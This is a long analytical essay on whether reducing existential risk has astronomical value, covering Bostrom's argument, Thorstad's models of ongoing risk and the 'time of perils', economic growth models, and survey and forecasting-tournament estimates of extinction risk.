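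Thornley's own objection concerns fission, an imaginary process in which one person splits into two or more successors. He argues that person-affecting views either face fission versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting. In a fission version of the repugnant conclusion, for example, a woman might do best by splitting into a vast crowd of people with lives barely worth living. Such a case challenges the idea that we can avoid the total view's problems by focusing on what is good for particular people.

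A reader can give the total view some weight without being convinced of it. If she thinks it has a 10% chance of being right and multiplies by that figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is still worth 10 million lives. Bostrom says that we clearly should take moral uncertainty into account, but that exactly how to do so is an open question. The multiplication assumes that we can measure value on the same scale under both theories. It also means that the theory with the biggest numbers determines the decision, and those numbers could be negative.

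### If the future is bad

Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 90% chance of a good future, worth +1, and a 10% chance of a terrible one, worth −1. Survival then has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. But if the terrible future is worth −10, the expected value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Reducing extinction risk would then be harmful in expectation, and the vast size of the future would make the harm greater.

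On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and on some versions no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. People who hold these views are more likely to think the sum is negative. In 2013 Bostrom acknowledged that some theories include states much worse than death, but he left them out of his paper. He did suggest that a mature civilisation that failed to help suffering wild animals might count as a flawed realisation.

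In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that if reducing suffering is all that matters, a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly ought to do it. Smart meant this as an objection, and advocates of suffering-focused views generally reject the practical conclusion, citing other people's wish to live, the value of cooperating with those who disagree, and the chance that they themselves are wrong. They tend instead to prioritize preventing the worst futures in which humanity survives, such as lasting rule by sadists or vast numbers of suffering digital minds, over making survival more likely.

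This overlaps with maxipok, since Bostrom also counts a dismal and irreversible future as an existential catastrophe. But maxipok puts an empty universe and one full of torture in the same category, and the difference between them matters most to somebody focused on suffering.

Bostrom argues that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, we should keep our options open by preserving humanity and helping it become wiser. Ideally, humanity would also acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in the unlikely case that long deliberation favoured a quick end. This is a good reason for someone who is undecided to prefer survival. It is a weaker answer to the worry about cruel futures, because in those futures the people in charge are least likely to deliberate or to stop.

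### Discounting by date

Economists usually count later benefits for less than earlier ones. One reason is that later generations may be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. Pure time preference is something else: it counts *wellbeing* for less merely because it comes later. (The rates that governments use to appraise projects often mix the two.)

At a pure time preference of 1% a year, if the world's wellbeing stays constant, the value of all the years to come is

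1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 1/0.01 = 100 years' worth.

Summing over a billion years gives almost exactly the same figure, because the later terms are so small. Discounting shrinks Bostrom's Earth-only future from 10¹⁶ lives to the equivalent of a billion, so the cut in existential risk he considers, a millionth of a percentage point, is worth 10 lives. Including space settlement does not restore the lost value, because even 10³² people living 10,000 years from now would together count for far less than one person today.

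So a critic who accepts even a low rate of pure time preference has a complete answer to Bostrom, but such a rate is hard to accept. A death 1,000 years from now would count about one twenty-one-thousandth as much as a death today, and we should let 20,000 people die then to save one now. The Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting ethically indefensible in 1928. The economist Kenneth Arrow later defended some favouritism towards the present, arguing that treating all generations alike could require any one generation to save far too much. His argument is a good reason to limit what we must sacrifice for the future, but it does not show that a later death is less bad.

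The British government's Stern Review on climate change (2006) used a discount rate of 0.1% a year, and Bostrom notes that this figure stood for the probability of extinction. It amounts to a 9.5% chance that humanity dies out within a century. At this rate the same formula gives 1,000 years' worth, but here later people count for less only because they may never exist. The rate also depends on what we do, so permanently halving the annual risk would double the figure to 2,000 years. Stern's rate is therefore consistent with counting future people equally, since it reflects uncertainty about how long humanity will last.

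Fear of extinction might still make people behave as if they were impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who face both their own deaths and the end of the species. Having children can partly offset the risk of death, because the children will be there to enjoy what their parents leave behind. Nothing similar offsets the risk of extinction, so it always makes people in the model more impatient. Because they have reason to consume before extinction, they have less reason to invest in preventing it.

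### Reasons that do not add up lives

Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk is a "dominant priority" on many theories that add up value, and a very important concern on many others. A dominant priority outweighs nearly everything else even when the reduction in risk is minute, while a very important concern must still be weighed against others.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, wrote in 1989 that we should see the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that people share and that includes science, the arts, cultural traditions and our hopes for our grandchildren. In his view, we owe this project some loyalty, and extinction would end it. But Adams also counts a more just and peaceful society as part of the project, so fighting poverty serves it too. On his account, everything else in the project depends on survival, but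 it doesn't follow that a tiny increase in the odds of survival should come before justice.

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that we depend on future people more than we realise. He asks readers to imagine that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die peacefully, or that no more children will ever be born. He expects that many of us would then lose confidence in the point of what we do, from cancer research to writing novels. This gives people alive today a strong interest in having successors, though it is less clear how many generations of them. Few people find their work pointless on learning that the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so Scheffler's reason seems to weaken the further away extinction is, whereas Bostrom's total keeps growing.

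Johann Frick's view of how long humanity should last is closer to Bostrom's. Frick defends the asymmetry, so he cannot appeal to the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) he argues that humanity is valuable in itself, and that we have reason to ensure it survives as long as possible. We might value an animal species or a great painting in roughly this way, wanting to preserve it rather than make as many copies as we can. Frick can therefore explain why a painless end to humanity would be a grave loss. But his argument gives no reason to multiply that loss by 10¹⁶ lives, since a smaller humanity would preserve the same value. Ensuring humanity's survival would dominate other goals only for someone who thought this value infinite or superior to all others.

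In *The Precipice*, Ord draws on Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. He suggests that we should pass on the knowledge and institutions we inherited, since we can never repay the people who left them to us. If humanity died out, it could also never make amends for its past wrongs. Bostrom had mentioned a similar duty of custody in 2013. A trustee must take good care of what she holds, but she does not normally have to give up everything else to make it one-in-a-billion safer. These duties therefore also support treating existential risk reduction as important, but not as overriding every other concern. Ord treats them as additional to the value of the future, which he thinks is enormous.

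As Bostrom notes, James Lenman argued in 2002 that it largely doesn't matter when humanity ends, provided it isn't too soon. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024), by contrast, defends the view that only the welfare of future lives gives us reason to prevent extinction. It argues that if we add further values, they conflict with welfare in ways their defenders cannot plausibly resolve. For example, people might have to choose between continuing their own civilisation and making way for much happier successors. If the paper is right, a reader who rejects the total view may have fewer alternatives than Adams and Frick suggest.

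### How people judge extinction

Bostrom also offers a democratic argument. If most people would, on reflection, favour reducing existential risk, those who think policy should follow informed public deliberation have reason to support such efforts. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested how people reason about Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and his 99% death toll with 80%, to make recovery more plausible.

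Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put them in that order from best to worst then said which step was larger in terms of badness. Schubert and colleagues counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the step from 80% to 100%. Participants in the control condition saw only the bare outcomes, while other groups saw one of four variations:

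- *Zebras*: the victims were zebras instead of people.
- *Sterilisation*: the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them.
- *Long term*: the instructions asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and said that humanity could recover if some people survived.
- *Utopia*: any humanity that survived would go on to a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way.

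| Sample | Control | Zebras | Sterilisation | Long term | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

The percentages cover only people who gave the expected ranking. Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Every variation produced a statistically significant increase in the share who found extinction uniquely bad, except sterilisation in the US sample and utopia among people already devoted to the cause.

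Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. That fits the results, but the utopia condition also supplied two premises of Parfit's argument, that humanity would recover and that its future would be good. Someone in the control group who doubted either premise could have been reasoning soundly. When directly prompted to think about the long term, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first step was larger.

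In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. The same people were close to neutral on the central claim of the total view, that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

Schubert and colleagues ran the American and Oxford replications themselves. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) did not repeat the three-outcome test, but found that 69% of 185 Americans, 70% of 143 Chinese participants and 66% of another 251 Americans thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons the first American group endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress and a duty to protect future generations, which are closer to Adams's and Ord's arguments than to a sum of lives.

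When the 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% to become society's highest priority. Coleman and colleagues then trained some of another 568 Americans in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes and told them to apply it. The trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did.

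## How much the future is worth if danger continues

Even if every future life counts equally, the value of preventing extinction depends on how many people will live. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity will last a billion years. If each century brings another chance of extinction, humanity will probably die out long before then, and preventing a catastrophe in this century may only delay extinction.

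David Thorstad explores the consequences of this in *High risk, low reward*. He grants the total view and the rule of maximising expected value, so his argument applies even to readers who accept all of Bostrom's ethics. He is responding to people who believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. He argues that the first belief undermines the second.

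### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. (Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, which leaves out the stagnant and flawed futures on Bostrom's list.)

Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

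v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The probability of extinction this century falls by fr. If humanity survives the century, it gets v for this century and then faces the same future as before:

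v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The gain is the extra chance of survival times the value of survival, or fr × v/r = fv. The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk adds more to the chance of survival, but the future being saved is worth less because it is likely to be shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century.

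The contrast with Bostrom's 2013 figure is stark. Assume that a century holds about 10¹⁰ lives, which is ten times his number, and that the risk is 20%. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, or 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point is worth

10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 500 lives,

where he had 100 million. He multiplied by ten million centuries, and the simple model multiplies by five.

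### Attempts to repair the model

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions to see whether the value becomes astronomical again. Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. That comparison is even worse for the pessimist, because a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%.

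Later centuries might also be worth more than ours, if they hold more people with better lives. Under linear growth, the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. Under quadratic growth, that century is worth N² times the present one, and the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix adds cubic growth, which roughly fits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

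| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 7.5 × 10⁷v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 × 10⁶v | 7.5 × 10¹⁰v |

Growth raises all the figures, but it raises the optimist's far more than the pessimist's. Thorstad also warns that cubic growth would have to start soon. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in nine of lasting a thousand years, so an expansion that begins after that loses most of its expected value.

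If value grew exponentially, the future's expected value could be infinite even if the danger continued. At a 20% risk per century, growth of 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year, would be enough. But that growth would have to continue forever, and Thorstad points out that even today's economic growth cannot. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

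The last way to repair the argument is to suppose that action today lowers the risk in *every* century. Cutting each century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. Complete safety for the next N centuries, followed by a return to the old risk, is worth N centuries. The gain would be astronomical only if the risk stayed almost zero for an immense time, and Thorstad doubts that any institution founded now could keep it that low millions of years from now.

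Existential risk is still important. Cutting it from 20% to 18% is worth 0.1v, which is a billion lives if a century has 10¹⁰ lives, so anyone who could do it should. But the simple model doesn't support Bostrom's claim that even the tiniest cut outweighs any ordinary good.

### The time of perils

The repair that Thorstad thinks could work is the time of perils, a phrase he takes from Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries at risk r, and the risk then drops permanently to s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

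fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain while the danger lasts, which is always less than one century. The second is the gain from reaching safety, and it can be enormous. Take a 20% risk for two centuries, a 0.1% risk afterwards, and a cut of one-tenth now:

- During the danger: 0.1 × (1 − 0.8²) × v = 0.036v.
- Afterwards: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v = 15.98v.

The total is about 16v. (The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for this case, but his table has 16v. The figure of 160v belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

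| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The expected-value argument therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, with someone who faces the same daily odds for a year. The person at risk only this weekend should do a great deal to stay alive until Monday. Someone at risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

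If both conditions hold strongly enough, so that the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low, Bostrom's estimate roughly holds. For example, the risk might be 20% per century for two centuries and one in ten million per century after that. With Bostrom's population of a billion, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth about 80 million lives, close to his original 100 million.

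Pessimists about existential risk have particular difficulty expecting the risk to fall. They think it is high because new technologies have given people unprecedented power to destroy, and later technologies will presumably be even more powerful. They need a reason to think humanity will learn to control them.

Sagan's reason was his hope that our wisdom would catch up with our power. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks the idea lacks detail and tests these two virtues. If humanity were united, a country with 5% of the world's people would act for twenty times as many people, so unity could make extinction at most twenty times as important to it. That is a big change, but much smaller than the drop in risk that pessimists need. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more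 patient than they are. The calculation about unity seems incomplete because it measures only how much a united humanity would care about extinction, and unity might also end the arms races that create some of the danger.

### Would a richer world buy safety?

Economists have proposed a more definite mechanism. In the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner divides workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Risk rises with the output of consumer goods, C, and falls with the output of safety, H:

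risk = constant × Cᵋ × H⁻ᵝ.

If both outputs double, the risk is multiplied by 2ᵋ⁻ᵝ. Growth that keeps the same split between the two sectors therefore makes the world more dangerous if ε is larger than β, and safer if it is smaller. But a society that gets richer has reason to change the split, because each extra dollar of consumption adds less to an already comfortable life, while the life itself becomes more worth protecting. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". If ε is not much larger than β, and the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough, the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero. The risk then follows a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling as people get richer, as some forms of pollution have done.

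Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, consumption creates the danger in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Moving workers into safety may not help much against these, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research into deflecting asteroids because people could also use the technology to steer one towards the Earth. Second, Thorstad doubts that societies will choose the best policy, because each country bears only a fraction of the global risk and would rather leave the cost of reducing it to others. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post about the paper, had similarly argued that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous weapons however rich it is.

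In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) changed the model and said they believed it was robust to Thorstad's criticism. They agree with him that if the risk is high now, humanity can hope for a long future only if the danger is temporary. But they don't count a low constant risk as safe, because it eventually kills everyone. Humanity has some chance of never succumbing only if all future risks add up to a finite total. For instance, if the risk is 20% this century and halves each century after, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving all of them.

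In the new model, technology itself is dangerous. Let A be the level of technology and x the fraction of its potential that society chooses to use, so that consumption is A × x. The risk at any moment is

risk = constant × Aᵅ × xᵝ, where β is greater than α and greater than 1.

For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology advances sixteenfold and society uses only an eighth of its potential, consumption still doubles, but the risk falls to a quarter of its earlier level, because 16 × (1/8)² = 1/4. People can therefore get both richer and safer if they keep giving up a growing share of what technology could provide. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that even a planner who discounts the future may choose to do this, because "safety is a luxury" that becomes more attractive with wealth.

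This answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption. It is a weaker answer to his doubts about safety technology, because the model assumes that β is greater than α, which already guarantees that enough restraint can outpace the danger. The planner also acts for the whole world and has no rivals. The model therefore shows how a time of perils could end, but not that ours is likely to.

Slowing technology down can also raise the total risk by keeping humanity in a dangerous stage for longer. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through is about 37% if the stage lasts 100 years and about 61% if it lasts 50. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up all technology in balance usually lowers the total risk, or leaves it unchanged if catastrophe was inevitable anyway. But in one of their examples, dangerous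 technology speeds up while safety measures keep to their old timetable, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

Some dangers come from developing a technology, as when a laboratory runs a risky experiment. Running the same experiments sooner doesn't necessarily change the total risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that hurrying them can make them more dangerous, so there may be a limit to how fast growth should be. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

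### Space and advanced AI

Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle space. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% risk of dying out per century, the chance of all ten dying out in the same century would be about one in ten million. Asteroid risk is independent in this sense, since an asteroid that hits the Earth will not also hit Mars, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad thinks that a machine capable of taking over the Earth could probably also reach a few colonists on Mars, and that people who could release a pandemic here could probably send it there. Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but he expects that it will take millennia to establish them, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

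The largest gap in *High risk, low reward* is its treatment of advanced AI. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. Yet many of the pessimists he answers, including Ord, think AI is a large part of today's risk. On their view, the danger is high because of a transition to advanced AI that might take decades, and a well-designed system could then guard against other threats for as long as it lasted. That would meet both of Thorstad's conditions.

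Lasting safety through AI would also require the transition to go well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models an economy in which AI-driven growth raises the risk of extinction if nobody mitigates it, and calls for stronger safeguards. A single entity could also make a fatal mistake or lock in bad values. So AI gives pessimists a more plausible route to lasting safety than wisdom or Martian colonies, but not a dependable one.

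### Three errors in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes particular calculations. The first mistake is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in a single century. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁸ lives only if it raises the chance of lasting the full ten million centuries by 10⁻⁸. If the risk p is the same in every century, then even to have a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long we need

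(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁸,

which gives a risk of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.) That is about 100,000 times lower than pessimists think the risk is today, so a cut that sounds minute turns out to be vast. Every later generation would also have to cooperate. If ours runs a one-in-ten risk, it would take 100,000 generations with no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

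This criticism assumes that the risk would otherwise stay constant. If the risk will collapse after two dangerous centuries, a tiny reduction today can raise humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸. Thorstad says he mostly leaves this "time of perils" scenario out of the paper, so he has identified a hidden premise in Bostrom's calculation rather than an arithmetic error.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They used three estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, and assumed that it would result in the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life, equivalent to a population of ten billion lasting a million years. But people the programme saves from a plague may still die in a nuclear war. Thorstad recalculates the cost per year of life saved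 with a total risk of 20% per century, first assuming that the programme works in every century and then that it works only in this one.

| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original cost | With other risks, all centuries | With other risks, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
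| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

(Thorstad gives $5, but his inputs produce $0.50.) He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, and no figure in the last column is that low. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so by their standards the programme is very good value on the first row and may still be worth funding on the second. If the total risk is 1%, the figure in the second row of the last column falls to between $1,800 and $5,000.

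The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates have fallen from more than 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are already below the level that keeps a population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the worldwide rate settles at 1.66. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe, compared with the 50 million billion MacAskill had pictured.

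Thorstad also shows that the speed of settlement matters in a model by Christian Tarsney. In the model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. When Thorstad adds the assumption that each settlement needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out another, the risk has to be below 0.145%, nearly ten times lower.

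These are good reasons not to treat the capacity of the Earth or the galaxy as a forecast, but the birth-rate projection is much less convincing as a forecast for a billion years. In the forum discussion of *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that selection will probably raise birth rates at some point, because people who want large families leave more descendants. Thorstad had anticipated this argument and replied that birth rates are falling fast even in the most fertile groups, and that children often do not share their parents' wish for many children. Greenblatt also points out that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and that no group clearly opposes them. Thorstad notes that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space. If birth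 rates stayed below replacement for ever, humanity would die out, so on the total view raising them would be another way to prevent extinction.

### How likely is lasting safety?

In the same discussion, Philip Trammell said that Greaves and MacAskill had already answered Thorstad's claim that long-term effects determine the best option in relatively few choices. A donor can always give to asteroid monitoring, and on their estimates that does more good in the long term than the best global health charity does in the short term. Other commenters replied that longtermists mostly fund work with much less predictable effects, such as work on AI. One added, echoing Thorstad's point about background risk, that finding asteroids is worth much less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose if AI may kill everyone within a few decades.

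Uncertainty about later risk is a more serious problem for Thorstad's models, because he fixes one level of risk at a time and nobody knows the true one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity an expected 1,000 years, and 0.01% gives it 10,000. If the two estimates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years. That corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, because the lower estimate contributes most of the expected years.

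The effect is stronger over longer periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) illustrates Thorstad's argument with a risk of 0.001% every thousand years, which gives humanity only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk is ten times lower, the chance rises to 37%. Hardly anyone could tell these two risks apart, and a person who can't should not be confident that humanity will die out early.

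Uncertainty about the level of risk is not enough to restore Bostrom's numbers, however. Someone who considers every constant risk from 0 to 100% per century equally likely should expect humanity to last about 16 of the next ten million centuries, because she gives almost no weight to the extremely low risks that would let it last. If she instead gives a 1% chance to a future in which the risk soon falls to one in ten million per century, that possibility alone adds about 60,000 centuries to the expected total, but it adds only about six if she gives it a one-in-a-million chance.

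Thorstad has shown that the usual arguments for lasting safety are weak. That is a good reason to doubt that lasting safety is likely, but not much of a reason to put its chance as low as one in a million. A critic who puts it that low needs evidence that the danger will continue, and the claim that technology will always favour destruction over protection is as speculative as the claim that it won't.

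## Whether the risk can be estimated and reduced

Bostrom multiplies the value of the future by an assumed reduction in existential risk. A funder needs to know how likely a catastrophe is this century and how much a particular project would change that probability.

### Where the numbers come from

Bostrom points out that our species has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to kill us in the next hundred. If the natural risk were 1% per century, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. At 0.01% per century, it would be 82%. But this record can't be used to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens or advanced AI, and Bostrom thinks most of the risk comes from new technologies like these.

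Analysts can estimate the risk of nuclear war by counting near misses, such as the 1983 false alarm in which a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and multiplying their frequency by the chance that one leads to war. If there is one serious alarm every ten years and each has a 1% chance of leading to war, the risk is 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century. Historians can supply the frequency, but the 1% is a guess, and estimating the risk of extinction requires another guess about how likely a nuclear war is to cause it.

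In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept a calculated probability only for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

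Extrapolation works much less well where technology and society are changing. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal writes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that the estimate would apply to current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

The remaining estimates come from expert judgement. An informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford produced a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. In 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for existential risk this century "fairly typical" among people who had examined the question, and warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six falls in the same range. This agreement counts for less because people who think extinction is a negligible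 risk rarely attend conferences or write books about it.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates of existential risk by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other relevant subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade each other.

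The tournament discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* defined a "catastrophe" as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a human population below 5,000. The article notes that even the Black Death might not qualify as a catastrophe, because its deaths were spread over decades.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had identified slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize for predicting survival to 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Participants who predicted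 the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest. The organisers also awarded prizes for good written arguments.

The table compares Ord's estimates with some of the median forecasts for 2100 reported by Hadshar and in the institute's announcement. We should expect Ord's estimates to be somewhat higher because they cover every kind of existential catastrophe and run to 2120.

| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction | Domain experts: extinction | Ord: existential catastrophe |
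|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Natural causes (excluding disease) | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |

For a catastrophe that humanity might survive, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%. Individuals also differed in ways the medians don't show. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, with seven participants excluded.

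Four months of discussion changed few minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the arguments were spread too thinly over 59 questions, and said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and is strongly interested in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters).

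*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, considers the less flattering explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, as people might when no outcome could embarrass them for decades. This fits the results better than impartial weighing of each other's evidence, which should have moved participants closer together. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. In a follow-up exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

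Estimates of extinction risk can depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thinks the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed considered views.

### Does a good record help?

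By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

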